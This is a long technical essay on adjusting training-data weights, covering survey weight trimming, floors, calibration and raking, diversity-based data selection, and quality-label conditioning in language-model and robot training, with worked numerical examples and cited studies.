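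Diffusion policies generate a movement by gradually removing noise from a random one. They may be harder to fit exactly because training adds fresh noise to an example each time it is used. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) warns that even the best weights leave such a policy biased when the training mixture includes poor demonstrations. It doesn't settle whether that bias grows with further training, as the theory for classifiers would suggest.

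## What does capping extreme weights gain and cost?

A single very large weight can dominate an average or disrupt a training run. In an example from An and colleagues, a weight of 6 made every step overshoot. Survey statisticians trim such weights by choosing a cap, reducing every larger weight to it, and often raising the other weights slightly to restore the total. Trimming makes estimates less noisy but moves them away from what the untrimmed weights would give.

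### Where extreme weights come from

The National Center for Education Statistics runs the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American students. According to the center's *NAEP 2022 Weighting Procedures* (2026), large student weights usually result from several factors multiplied together. A school's chance of selection depends on its listed enrollment, so if the list shows 40 eighth-graders and the school has 400, its students can end up with ten times the intended weight. If half of the sampled students then miss the test, the weights of the other half double.

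With exponential preference weights, adding to an example's score multiplies its weight. At β = 0.5, a score that is 2 points too high makes the weight about 55 times too large.

Other large weights are justified. *A Weight Trimming Approach to Achieve a Comparable Increase to Bias* (Van de Kerckhove, Mohadjer and Krenzke, 2014) describes an international survey of adult skills in which most countries with household samples interview one adult per household. Someone from a household with seven eligible adults therefore gets seven times the weight of someone who lives alone. Capping that weight would underrepresent people in large households.

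### Rules for setting a cap

Suppose a dataset has 990 examples with a weight of 1 and 10 with a weight of 30. The table shows the cap that each of five common rules would set.

| Rule | Formula for the cap | Cap in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple of the median | 3.5 × median | 3.5 |
| Median plus spread | median + 4 × interquartile range | 1 |
| Contribution to variance | √(10 × average squared weight), repeated | 4.2 |
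| Adult-skills survey | 3.5 × median × √(Kish's design effect) | 8.6 |
| Lowest estimated error | the cap with the lowest estimated mean squared error | depends on what is measured |

NAEP uses the first rule. It starts with a multiple of 3.5 and raises that multiple if the cap affects too many students, as happened with private schools in 2022.

The interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, is zero in the example because nearly all the weights are equal, so the second rule cancels the weighting. The rule works better when weights vary smoothly. Potter and Zheng (2015), in *Methods and Issues in Trimming Extreme Weights in Sample Surveys*, drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 US census tracts, and the rule gave a cap of about 206 in every sample.

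The third rule, which survey statisticians call "contribution to entropy," compares each squared weight with the average squared weight. An enormous weight raises that average and therefore the cap. Among Potter and Zheng's samples, the one with the largest weight (12,864) also got the highest cap under this rule (1,312). They applied the rule only once per sample. Repeating it lowers the cap, from 10 to 4.2 in the example.

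The adult-skills survey wanted to trim about equally few people in every country, so its cap rises when a country's weights vary more.

Only the last rule uses the measurements themselves. The statistician tries several caps and estimates the error each one produces, assuming that the estimate with uncapped weights is correct on average. The best cap can differ by question, so a survey with hundreds of questions could need hundreds of caps, which is one reason to prefer a cruder rule.

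After trimming the large weights, a statistician can multiply the others by a constant to restore the original total, as *Approaches to Improving Survey-Weighted Estimates* (Chen, Elliott and colleagues, 2017) explains. With a cap of 5, the ten large weights lose 250 in total, and the other 990 rise from 1 to 1.25. Restoring the total matters when estimating a total, such as the number of unemployed people. For an average or a training loss, only the ratios between weights matter, so a cap of 5 with this adjustment has the same effect as a cap of 4 without it.

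The statistician's choice of which examples to compare matters more. NAEP computes a separate median weight for each of many groups of students. In one of its 2022 assessments, it grouped students from schools it had oversampled to include more Black, Hispanic and American Indian students separately from students at other schools. Without separate groups, a cap could remove differences in weight that the sample design requires.

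### When a cap reduces the error

In the example, the ten large weights make up 23.3% of the total weight and reduce the effective sample size to 167. Capping weights at 5 lowers the ten weights' share to 4.8% and raises the effective sample size to 872.

Suppose the measurements have a variance of 1 within each group, and the two groups' averages differ by d. If the full weights are right, then:

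- Without a cap, the weighted average has a variance of 1/167 = 0.0060 and no bias.
- With the cap, the variance is 1/872 = 0.0011, and the bias is (0.233 − 0.048) · d = 0.184d.

The mean squared error is the variance plus the squared bias, so the cap lowers it if 0.0011 + 0.034d² is less than 0.0060, which requires d to be below about 0.38. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) for several values of d, along with the best possible cap.

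| Difference between groups, d | Error without a cap | Error with a cap of 5 | Best cap | Error with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.077 | 0.034 | 1 | 0.032 |
| 0.2 | 0.077 | 0.050 | 8 | 0.049 |
| 0.5 | 0.077 | 0.098 | 20 | 0.068 |
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.188 | 27 | 0.074 |

Depending on the cap, capping can more than halve the error or more than double it, and the data give little indication of which will happen. With only ten examples in the smaller group, an estimate of d has a standard error of 0.32, so we can barely distinguish a d of 0.2 from one of 0.5. Van de Kerckhove and colleagues likewise note that the bias from trimming can be hard to estimate, which is why most of the rules focus on variance.

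A cap should also loosen as a dataset grows. With ten times as many examples of each kind, the variances fall by a factor of ten but the bias stays the same, so the cap of 5 helps only if d is below 0.12. A simulation in *Model Averaging Methods for Weight Trimming* (Elliott, 2008) shows the same pattern for the choice between full weights and no weights. When Elliott fitted a straight line to a curved relationship, the unweighted slope had a lower mean squared error than the weighted slope with 50 observations (0.203 against 0.274), but the weighted slope had a lower error with 500 (0.032 against 0.040).

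### What surveys have found

In many surveys, trimming reduces the variance substantially and barely changes the results. Little, Lewitzky and Heeringa (1997) examined the National Comorbidity Survey, which measured how common psychiatric disorders were in the United States in the early 1990s. Weighting changed the estimated rates only modestly, but it greatly increased their variance unless the weights were trimmed. *Design and field procedures in the US National Comorbidity Survey Replication Adolescent Supplement* reports that modest trimming meaningfully reduced the mean squared error in a later survey of about 10,000 adolescents.

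In a survey of Brazilian physicians, capping the weights at 4 reduced their coefficient of variation from 76% to 49%, according to *Impacts of gender disparities in mental health and quality of life*. By Kish's formula, this should reduce the variance by 21%. The observed reduction was 18%, and the estimates moved by less than 0.3 percentage points.

Statisticians who plan for extreme weights seldom need to cap them. NAEP limits its weighting adjustments at earlier stages, and in 2022 it trimmed the weights of only 35 of about 483,700 students in its main assessments. In 2017, it trimmed the weights of 149 of about 826,000 students, according to NCES's *Trimming of Student Weights for the 2017 Assessment*.

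Trimming can also increase the variance. Potter and Zheng selected census tracts with probability proportional to population, so a tract with a tenth as many people had ten times the weight. It also had roughly a tenth as many residents aged 45 to 64, so weight times count was about the same for every tract and the estimated total was very stable. Capping the weights made these products less equal and the total less stable. Trimming reduced the mean squared error for the three of their five measurements that were only weakly correlated with the weights, but it could increase the error when the correlation was strong.

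A high effective sample size after trimming proves little by itself, since equal weights would give 100%. In *Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* (2026), a cap raised the effective size from 0.5% to 93.5% of the sample. But the two groups that the weighting was meant to make comparable still differed by about 2.2 standard deviations, far above the target of 0.1.

### Clipping in reinforcement learning

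Machine learning has its own versions of trimming. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. To save time, some computers can generate answers while others update the model, but the answers then come from a slightly outdated version. Developers correct for this with importance sampling, which weights each answer by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one.

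For a whole answer, this weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the current model gives each of 500 tokens a 1% higher probability, the weight is 145. Developers therefore often truncate the weights, which is the same as trimming, or mask them, which means discarding every answer whose weight exceeds the limit. (Clipping is the general name for keeping a ratio within limits.)

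Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, tested weight limits of 2 and 8 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning grade-school math from answers up to 12 updates old. Truncating the weights of whole answers at 8 delayed training collapse longest but didn't reliably prevent it. Truncating them at 2 did worse. Masking whole answers was worse still, because at either limit it could discard nearly all of them.

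Before a collapse, the effective sample size fell sharply. Huang and colleagues therefore kept the cap of 8 but also scaled each update in proportion to the square root of the effective sample size as a share of the batch. If that share falls to a quarter of its usual value, the update is half as large. They calculated the share from the weights before capping, because capping would hide the drop. They also changed the baseline, a number subtracted from every reward to reduce noise.

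With both changes, a 7-billion-parameter model trained stably on answers up to 128 updates old. With answers up to 10 updates old, it scored 71.6% on a set of competition math problems. Ordinary training, which waits for fresh answers, scored 72.0% but took 45% more computing time. The cap helped in these experiments, but it wasn't enough by itself.

### Capping preference weights

In surveys and reinforcement learning, the bias from capping weights is how far the result remains from a known target. Capping preference weights moves the result back toward the original data, which is a bias only to the extent that the developer trusts the scorer.

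A cap can even reduce bias if the largest weights are wrong. *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting* reports simulations that estimated a treatment's effect using weights based on each person's predicted chance of receiving it. When the prediction model had the wrong form, capping the top 13% of weights reduced the bias from 30.3% to 6.5%. With a more flexible model, the best cap only reduced it from 11.6% to 9.0%. Caps stricter than the best one substantially increased the bias in every case.

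A cap would also limit the damage from the glitch described earlier, which gave a random 1% of clips nearly all the weight. At β = 1, a cap of 20 (the weight of a clip with a score of 3) would reduce those clips' share of the weight to 11% and raise the effective amount of data from about 0.4% to 31%.

A cap does much less for rare behaviors. Under preference weighting, a rare behavior that the policy needs tends to have some of the smallest weights, so a cap can help it only indirectly, by taking weight away from everything above the cap. In surveys, by contrast, large weights often belong to people whom the sample underrepresents, so a cap can make those people's share too small. NCES warns that large weights cause the most variance when they belong to rare or atypical cases.

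In the made-up set of 1,000 shirt-folding clips, exponential weighting with β = 0.5 gave each clean fold a weight of 403, each slow fold 55 and each regrasp 7.4. Most of the clips are clean folds, so the median weight is 403, and a cap of 3.5 times the median, about 1,400, would change nothing. A cap of 55 would give clean and slow folds the same weight, yet it would raise the regrasps, which make up 10% of the clips, from 0.25% of the total weight to only 1.5%.

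A cap cannot help an example whose weight is zero. The RA-BC rule of Chen, Yu and colleagues already has a maximum weight of 1, but it still removed the first half of the retreat in the earlier example of a slipping sleeve.

### Adding a floor

A weight floor is the minimum weight an example can have, whatever its score. Statisticians sometimes set one too. Chen, Elliott and colleagues describe a form of trimming that keeps every survey weight at 1 or above, so that each person in the sample represents at least one person. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) raises weights below a lower limit L to L and lowers those above an upper limit U to U.

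With a two-sided limit, all the examples below L end up with the same weight. A smoother floor keeps them in order. If the weights w have an average of 1, the developer can replace each one with

(1 − λ)w + λ

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. A behavior's new share of the total weight is then (1 − λ) times its share under the preference weights, plus λ times its share in the original data. A developer who samples examples can get the same result by drawing a fraction λ of each batch evenly from the whole dataset and the rest according to the weights.

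The floor guarantees that no example becomes rarer by more than a factor of 1/λ in the reweighted data. With λ = 0.1, a model that fits those data perfectly gives every response at least a tenth of its original probability.

A cap and a floor solve different problems. The table shows their effects on the earlier set of 10,000 demonstrations, which has normally distributed scores and steep exponential weights (σ/β = 2). The cap reduces the top 5% of weights to the 95th percentile, and the floor uses λ = 0.1. The last column gives the weight of a demonstration that scores one standard deviation below average.

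| Weights | 10,000 demonstrations act like | Rise in average score, in standard deviations | Weight of a low-scoring demonstration, relative to the average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 180 | 2.00 | 1.8% |
| With the cap | 2,500 | 1.33 | 3.4% |
| With the floor | 230 | 1.80 | 12% |
| With both | 2,900 | 1.20 | 13% |

The cap restores most of the effective sample size that can be restored here, while the floor provides most of the increase in weight for low-scoring demonstrations. The cap also compares well with gentler weighting, because raising the temperature β enough to reach an effective size of 2,500 would raise the score by only 1.17.

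The floor's effect depends on the scale of the weights. RA-BC weights run from 0 to 1, so their average is below 1. If the average were 0.25, using λ = 0.1 without first rescaling the weights to average 1 would give the original data 31% of the influence instead of 10%.

A floor readmits bad data along with good. Suppose 2% of the frames show recoveries, 20% show fumbles, and the scorer gives both a weight of zero. Any floor then gives fumbles ten times as much total weight as recoveries. With λ = 0.1, recoveries get 0.2% of the total weight and fumbles get 2%. Raising recoveries to 1% would require λ = 0.5, which would raise fumbles to 10%.

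Long training could make this worse, because the effect of low weights can fade in a large network. A small floor is therefore safer in a short run than in a run with many passes over a small dataset.

The developer can readmit fewer fumbles by having people mark the clearest mistakes and leaving those frames at zero weight. The floor then applies only to the remaining frames, which should contain a higher proportion of useful behavior. If the recoveries are already labeled, the developer can set their share directly, without readmitting any fumbles.

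## Can weights be adjusted so that each behavior keeps its share?

A developer can adjust preference weights to give each behavior a chosen share of the total weight, as survey statisticians do for groups of people. If women make up 51% of a country but 60% of the people who answered a survey, the statistics office can multiply each woman's weight by 0.85 and each man's by 1.225 so that the weighted sample matches the census. This method, called weight calibration, changes the weights as little as possible while making chosen totals come out right. It is unrelated to the other common meaning of calibration, the accuracy of a model's probabilities.

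### The closest weights with the right totals

Deville and Särndal (1990), in *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling*, put the idea in a general form, and their journal article of 1992 made it standard practice. Each example k has a starting weight d_k and a list of numbers x_k that describes it, such as a 1 for the behavior it shows and a 0 for every other behavior. The statistician looks for new weights w_k that

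minimize Σ d_k · G(w_k / d_k)

subject to Σ w_k · x_k = t

Here t is the list of required totals. G is a penalty that is zero when a weight stays the same and grows as the ratio of new to old moves away from 1. A common choice is G(r) = r ln r − r + 1. If the old and new weights have the same total, this minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the new weighted data to the old. The solution is then

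w_k = d_k · exp(λ · x_k)

where λ contains one number for each required total. The only work left is to find the λ that makes the totals come out right.

Calibration has the same form as exponential weighting. If the starting weight is exp(s/β), multiplying it by exp(λ) is the same as adding βλ to the score s. Calibration therefore adds the same amount, positive or negative, to the score of every example of a behavior.

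A squared penalty instead gives w_k = d_k · (1 + λ · x_k), which is easier to solve but can make some weights negative. In training, a negative weight would reward the policy for getting a demonstration wrong. The exponential formula avoids this but can produce very large weights, so Deville and Särndal also describe penalties that keep every multiplier between two limits. They show that in large samples the choice of penalty barely affects the variance of a survey estimate.

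### One set of groups: post-stratification

If each example belongs to exactly one group, no search for λ is necessary:

1. Add up the starting weights in each group.
2. Divide the group's required total by that sum.
3. Multiply every weight in the group by the result.

Statisticians call this post-stratification. Ardilly, Haziza and colleagues (2023), in *Jean-Claude Deville’s contributions to survey theory and official statistics*, note that all the penalties give the same weights in this case. Everyone in a group gets the same multiplier, and only one value gives the required total.

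Suppose a dataset has 1,000 demonstrations of three behaviors, and the developer wants each behavior to have its original share of the total weight.

| Behavior | Demonstrations | Mean preference weight | Share of weight | Share wanted | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary folding | 900 | 0.9 | 97.9% | 90% | 0.92 |
| Regrasping | 80 | 0.2 | 1.9% | 8% | 4.1 |
| Emergency stop | 20 | 0.05 | 0.1% | 2% | 16.5 |

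After the adjustment, all three behaviors have the same mean weight, 0.83. An example's share of the total weight is now

(share wanted for its behavior) × (its starting weight) / (sum of starting weights in its behavior)

The score still determines which regrasps count most, but it no longer affects how much regrasping counts relative to folding. If the scorer rates every regrasp too low by the same amount, exponential weighting shrinks all their weights by the same factor, which cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Calibration would remove the bias against dark shirts in the earlier example in the same way, if someone had recorded which shirts were dark.

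The equivalent for hard filtering is a separate cutoff for each behavior, such as keeping the top 30% of folds and the top 30% of regrasps.

### Several sets of groups: raking

A developer may want to fix the shares of shirt fabrics, lighting setups and robots as well as behaviors. Making a group for every combination of six behaviors, five fabrics, four lighting setups and three robots would produce 360 groups. Many would be empty, and few developers would have a target share for a combination as specific as regrasping silk in dim light. Raking adjusts the weights to match the shares for each attribute separately, so it needs only 18 targets, one for each behavior, fabric, lighting setup and robot.

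The procedure, which Deming and Stephan published in 1940, adjusts one set of shares at a time. Suppose the developer wants 10% recoveries and 40% dark shirts:

1. Multiply the weights so that the behaviors have the right shares.
2. Multiply them again so that the shirt colors do. This slightly upsets the behaviors.
3. Repeat both steps until the shares stop changing.

| Group | Preference weights | After step 1 | After step 2 | Final share |
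|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding, light shirt | 70.0% | 66.3% | 53.5% | 53.3% |
| Folding, dark shirt | 25.0% | 23.7% | 36.9% | 36.7% |
| Recovery, light shirt | 4.0% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 6.7% |
| Recovery, dark shirt | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.1% | 3.3% |

Two rounds are nearly enough here. Deville and Särndal mention harder cases that take 15 to 20 rounds and a faster method that usually solves them in 3 to 5 rounds.

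Raking gives the exponential solution from above, with one multiplier for the behavior and one for the shirt, but it controls only the totals for each. After raking, dark-shirt recoveries have 3.3% of the weight, whereas they would have 4% if recoveries were equally common with both colors. Before raking, the weighted data had fewer recoveries among dark shirts, and raking preserves that pattern, as measured by the odds ratio, even if the scorer created it.

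### Who decides the shares?

The multipliers are easy to calculate once the developer has chosen the shares, but there is no census to take the shares from. A survey's starting weights are also usually right on average. Ardilly and colleagues write that when everyone responds, the purpose of calibration is to correct a random distortion in the sample. In a large survey, the multipliers are then close to 1. Multipliers of 4.1 and 16.5 instead reverse a large change that the developer made deliberately by weighting. The procedure still works, but the theorems about its accuracy do not apply.

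The shares in the collected data may not be a good target. Somebody may have recorded 20 emergency stops because 20 seemed like a reasonable number, and the share of regrasps reflects how often the operators slipped, not how often the policy will. The target shares should depend on how much data the policy needs to learn each behavior, which only tests of trained policies can measure.

Changing the shares may also help the model. Most of the FineWeb-Edu filter's benefit, for example, came from changing the mix of topics and formats, and a developer who restored the original mix could have lost that benefit. So fixing the shares makes sense where the developer can predict what the model will need better than the scores do. I think this is more often true of emergency stops than of web topics.

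Some behaviors score low because they are bad. If fumbles were a fourth behavior in the table, restoring every original share would restore the fumbles too. The developer could set their share to zero instead, but only if fumbles and regrasps are labeled differently.

### Small labeling errors can undo the adjustment

Calibration needs a label on every example, and it is sensitive to mistakes in those labels. Suppose a classifier finds all 20 emergency stops but also mislabels 9 of the ordinary folds (1%) as emergency stops. The scorer rates ordinary folds highly, so these 9 have a total weight of 8.1, compared with 1 for the 20 real stops.

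Calibration gives the whole group 2% of the weight, and the real stops get 1/9.1 of that, or 0.22%, up from 0.12% before. The developer's summary would still show emergency stops at the intended 2%. People should therefore check the highest-weighted examples in each rare group, where mislabeled examples of a favored behavior will end up.

A behavior that nobody thought to name has no label, so its examples get the multiplier of whatever group they are in. The scorer can still push their weight toward zero within that group. The audit by behavior can miss this too, because it also starts from a list of named behaviors.

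### What a multiplier can't restore

No multiplier can restore a behavior's share if all its examples have zero weight. Deville and Särndal point out that the post-stratified estimate is undefined if a group is empty. Limits on the multipliers can also keep a behavior from reaching its share. In the example, a limit of 10 would leave emergency stops with at most 1.2% of the weight, so no solution would reach 2%.

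Adjusting the weights can preserve a behavior's share even if only a few of its examples still have any weight, but those few may not be enough for a model to learn the behavior. The table compares two sets of weights that would give the three behaviors the mean weights above. In both, every ordinary fold has a weight of 0.9.

| Weights of the rare behaviors | Effective size before calibration | Effective size after |
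|---|---|---|
| Every regrasp 0.2, every stop 0.05 | 934 | 1,000 |
| 16 regrasps and 1 stop at 1, the others at 0 | 917 | 588 |

In the first row, calibration makes all the weights equal and the effective size rises. In the second, the multipliers are the same, but a single emergency stop gets 2% of the total weight. A developer who samples by weight would draw that recording about 20 times in every 1,000, and the policy might learn to stop only with the shirt and lighting it shows.

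Large multipliers are therefore a warning sign, but the number of examples that still have weight matters more. A weight floor helps if the developer applies it before calibrating, since all 20 stops then have some weight to multiply. Merging small groups also helps, but gives the developer less control. Trimming the calibrated weights would reduce the variance but also undo part of the adjustment, so the developer would have to recalculate the shares afterwards.

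Calibration also depends on the score to pick the right examples within each behavior. Whether it can is doubtful for recoveries, where current progress scorers are weakest. In the earlier slipping-sleeve example, restoring the share of recovery frames would only put more weight on the second half of the retreat, and the policy would still have no example of how to begin it.

### Selecting for variety without labels

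Three recent methods for pretraining text are meant to keep a dataset broad without predefined categories. They differ mainly in what counts as a difference between two documents.

Leverage-score sampling compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar documents close together. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, build up the selection gradually:

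1. Scale each document's embedding z to length 1, and divide the corpus into batches.
2. Add a few documents from the batch at random.
3. Give every other document in the batch a leverage score, which measures how poorly the selection so far represents it:

   leverage = Σ z_i² / (σ_i² + λ)

Each i is one of the main directions in which the selected embeddings vary. σ_i² is the share of the selected data along that direction, z_i² is the new document's share along it, and λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
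4. Add the documents with the highest scores, recalculate, and repeat until the batch has supplied its quota.

Ma and colleagues prove that the score equals the relative growth in the squared volume that the selected embeddings span. Dividing by σ_i² also resembles inverse-probability weighting in survey statistics. If one direction has 98% of the selected data and another has 2%, a document along the first scores about 1 and a document along the second scores about 50.

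The method isn't designed to keep the original shares, though. Suppose the three behaviors in the earlier table lay along three separate directions and the developer wanted to keep 300 of the 1,000 demonstrations. Always choosing the rarest direction would select all 20 stops, all 80 regrasps and 200 ordinary folds. Regrasps would rise from 8% to about 27% of the data, whether or not the robot needed that large a share.

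Ma and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on web text, keeping 40% of the text for each model but selecting it in a different way. Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts program code, and lower is better.

| Selection | Average accuracy on seven language tests | Bits per byte on code | Code documents kept, compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 47.7% | 2.73 | 100% |
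| DCLM quality filter | 50.2% | 2.67 | 154% |
| Leverage scores | 48.9% | 2.56 | 187% |

The quality filter was better for general language and worse for code. Adding a large amount of dedicated code to the training data narrowed the gap on code but didn't close it. Ma and colleagues' conclusion that quality filters exclude code holds for only some of the filters they tested. The DCLM filter kept fewer code documents than leverage sampling but 50% more than random selection. Two of the other scorers, including QuRating, kept fewer than random selection.

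*Spokes* compares documents by what they would teach a model. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Spokes*, proceed as follows:

1. Calculate each document's gradient, the direction in which training on it would move the parameters of a small model. To save computation, use only the last two layers and compress the result to 1,024 numbers.
2. Give every document a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1.
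3. Measure the diversity of the weighted gradients with the G-Vendi score, exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), where p_i is the share of the variation along direction i. This is an effective number of directions, like the effective number of topics described earlier.
4. Adjust the weights to maximize

   α · ln(average quality) + (1 − α) · ln(diversity)

   where α sets the importance of quality.
5. Keep the documents with the highest weights and train on them equally.

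The quality scores came from the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The table shows average results on ten tests for models with about 1 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens from one of two datasets.

| Selection | DCLM | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.5 | 45.1 |
| Diversity only | 52.9 | 45.6 |
| Quality only | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Quality and diversity | 54.0 | 46.5 |

The combination came first on both datasets, although on DCLM its documents had a lower average quality score than those chosen for quality alone. Most of the gain from adding diversity on FineWeb comes from one test of yes-or-no questions, on which the model trained on text chosen for quality alone scored 49.5%, about what guessing would give, while the one trained on random text scored 64.1%. Without that test, choosing for quality alone beats random selection by 1.1 points, and adding diversity gains another 0.6 instead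 of 1.9. The method's main practical drawback is the computation needed to calculate gradients.

The third method gets its variety from the quality scores. In *Learning from the Best, Differently* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a language model grades a sample of documents on 11 criteria, such as depth of knowledge and correct grammar. Many of these grades are correlated, so selecting by their average mostly finds one type of document. The researchers use principal component analysis to replace the grades with uncorrelated combinations of them. They train a scorer for each of the first four combinations and take an equal amount of each scorer's top-scoring text. The four selections overlapped by only about 2%.

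Models with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 66.0% on five tests after training on this text, compared with 63.2% for random selection. Taking the top documents by the average of the four scores gave 58.6%, worse than random selection. Sampling from a pool seven times as large, ranked by the same average, raised this to 63.7%. These results suggest that the highest-scoring documents were too similar.

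The later combinations are harder to interpret. If two grades tend to agree, the first combination is roughly their sum and the second their difference. Principal component analysis doesn't determine the sign of that difference, so the top-scoring documents on the second combination could be either deep but narrow or broad but shallow. A high score on such a combination means that a document is unusual in a certain way, not necessarily that it is good. The method may work partly because it brings in different documents, and not because each group is the best of its kind.

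All three methods could reduce the kind of redundancy that *Quality over Quantity* found among high-scoring grasps. But they select for variety, not coverage, so they need cleaning or a quality score to keep out unusual junk. In robot data, a fumble may look as unusual as a recovery. An emergency stop may hardly look unusual if most of its frames show an ordinary fold and only the last few show the robot halting. None of the three studies tested its method on robots.

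These methods might be more useful to a roboticist for finding behaviors than for choosing training data. The roboticist could calculate leverage scores for the demonstrations that lost the most weight and watch the ones that least resemble the rest. They could then identify the useful behaviors among them and set each behavior's share by calibration.

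## Is it better to keep low-scored data and label it?

Caps, floors and calibration all adjust how much each example counts. Conditioning leaves the weights equal and gives the model each example's quality as an extra input. The developer attaches a mark, such as "good" or "bad," to every segment of the training data, and the model learns to predict actions from the observation and the mark together:

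L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(a_i | o_i, c_i)

Here c_i is the mark on example i. In use, the developer sets the mark to "good" every time.

### What a good mark does

With enough data and a flexible enough model, Bayes' rule gives the resulting policy:

π(a | o, good) = π(a | o) · P(good | o, a) / P(good | o)

The mark multiplies each action's original probability by the chance that such an action counts as good, and the denominator makes the results sum to one. If a score cutoff decides the marks, the result is the policy that hard filtering gives in that situation, so conditioning has an advantage over filtering only because data are limited.

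Suppose a dataset has 10,000 demonstrations, 1,000 of them good, and the policy only has to learn how far from the cuff to close the gripper. The right distance is a slope times the thickness of the fabric, plus an offset. Skilled and clumsy operators adjust for thickness in the same way, but the clumsy ones grip too close to the edge, so their offset differs. After filtering, the policy has to learn both numbers from the 1,000 good demonstrations. A conditioned policy still depends on those 1,000 for the good offset, but it learns the slope from all 10,000, which makes the slope's standard error less than a third as large.

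Much of what a robot has to learn is the same for skilled and clumsy operators, like the slope. A sleeve looks the same to the camera whoever is steering, so clumsy recordings can teach a policy to find sleeves as well as skilled ones can. For these shared skills, conditioning on the label keeps the effective sample size of the whole dataset. If clumsy operators also adjusted for thickness in the wrong way, the policy would need a separate slope for each group and this advantage would disappear.

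Keeping all the data also means that, in a run of fixed length, the policy trains on good segments only a tenth as often as it would after filtering. The developer can sample good segments more often without changing what the mark means, because the formula depends only on how common each action is among them.

### Recovery with a bad mark

Keeping low-scored data and conditioning the model on its labels doesn't necessarily protect rare behavior. Suppose that just after a sleeve slips, the operators regrasp it in 80% of recordings and keep folding in the other 20%. A progress scorer labels 10% of the regrasps and 50% of the continued folds as "good". Conditioning the model on the "good" label lowers the probability of a regrasp from 80% to 44%. If the scorer labels no regrasps as good, the probability falls to zero.

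The scorer might also mark everything that happens after a slip as bad. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, because the training data has no examples of that situation with a good mark. The model's behavior after a slip therefore depends on how the network generalizes. It might regrasp, because its training data includes regrasps, which filtering would have removed. It might also keep folding, because that is what usually follows a good mark.

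As with filtering, a developer who has labels for the behaviors can keep their overall shares unchanged by setting a separate cutoff for each one.

### The first large comparison in language models

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared conditioning with filtering and weighting. The models had 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The three tasks were avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information such as phone numbers, and writing Python code that follows the official style guide.

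An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code. For conditioning, the researchers put a good or bad marker in front of each one. For filtering, they dropped documents with low average scores and repeated the rest to keep the amount of training the same. They also tried weighting the data exponentially by either the score or the advantage, which is how far the score exceeded a predicted score.

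Conditioning cut the average toxicity score of the models' output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The researchers measured capabilities by estimating each model's KL divergence from a much stronger model. On all three tasks, no other method both produced less unwanted output and preserved more capability than conditioning did. Filtering also prevented unwanted output well, but it reduced capabilities more than any other method on the personal information and code style tasks. Both kinds of exponential weighting reduced unwanted output only slightly and still lowered capabilities considerably.

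The poor result for exponential weighting is a little surprising. The toxicity reward runs from −1 to 0, so at β = 1 the most toxic sentence still has 37% of the weight of a harmless one. At β = 0.1 that share would fall below 0.01%, and the method would be almost the same as filtering out individual toxic sentences. Korbak and colleagues chose the best of several settings, but the result may depend on the range they tried.

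In their tests on HumanEval, which measures whether a model can write working programs, conditioning did no better than filtering or exponential weighting. Filtering was the only method that matched ordinary training, and only when the models had 100 attempts at each problem. Filtering therefore had no capability penalty on code by that measure, although it had the largest penalty by the divergence measure. One possible reason is that the divergence measure favors models trained in the ordinary way and can count differences that don't affect whether a program works.

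Conditioning also reduced the variety of words in the models' output, though no method did so severely. Exponential weighting mostly preserved variety but made the text slightly more repetitive. A model trained on all the data can evidently still produce a narrower range of text.

The same scorers marked the training text and graded the output, so their mistakes wouldn't show up in the toxicity figures. The comparison of when to introduce the marks has the same limitation, but the score for personal information clearly rose the later the marks were introduced. It was 0.0013 with marks throughout training, 0.0018 with marks from the halfway point, and 0.0023 with marks only in the last tenth.

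### Labels in larger language models

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful text, so the model learned to predict the tag in such text. When the model generates text, a search procedure drops candidate continuations if the model predicts that the tag will come next. They also rewrote harmful pages to explain the dangers and added examples of refusals. The drop in the success rate of harmful requests, from 38.8% to 8.4%, came from all these measures together, so it doesn't show how much the tag contributed.

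Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens and varied when these safety measures began. Before any fine-tuning, and with ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely to go along with harmful requests. The safest models began with safe text and got the other measures after 20% or 60% of training. Steering with the tag, however, worked best when the measures began at the start of training.

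The model trained only on safe text also answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model that had the measures from the start. But their averages across seven tests were close, at 36.1% and 37.2%. The safe-only model was trained without the rewritten pages and the refusals as well as the tagged text, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labeling data rather than filtering it out.

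### How RECAP marks a robot's actions

Physical Intelligence's robot training method, RECAP, uses conditioning. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) say they chose it over exponential weighting because they wanted the policy to learn from poor attempts too. They argue that weighting is a kind of filtering, since it discards or sharply reduces the influence of much of the data.

RECAP works as follows:

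1. Train a value function, a network that predicts how many steps remain until the robot completes the task. A failed attempt counts as a very large number of steps.
2. Calculate each action's advantage, which measures how much better the next N steps went than the value function predicted. If V is minus the predicted number of remaining steps, then

   advantage = −N + V(N steps later) − V(now)

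3. Give the policy the words "Advantage: positive" if the advantage is above a threshold for the task and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Train it on all the data with this extra input.
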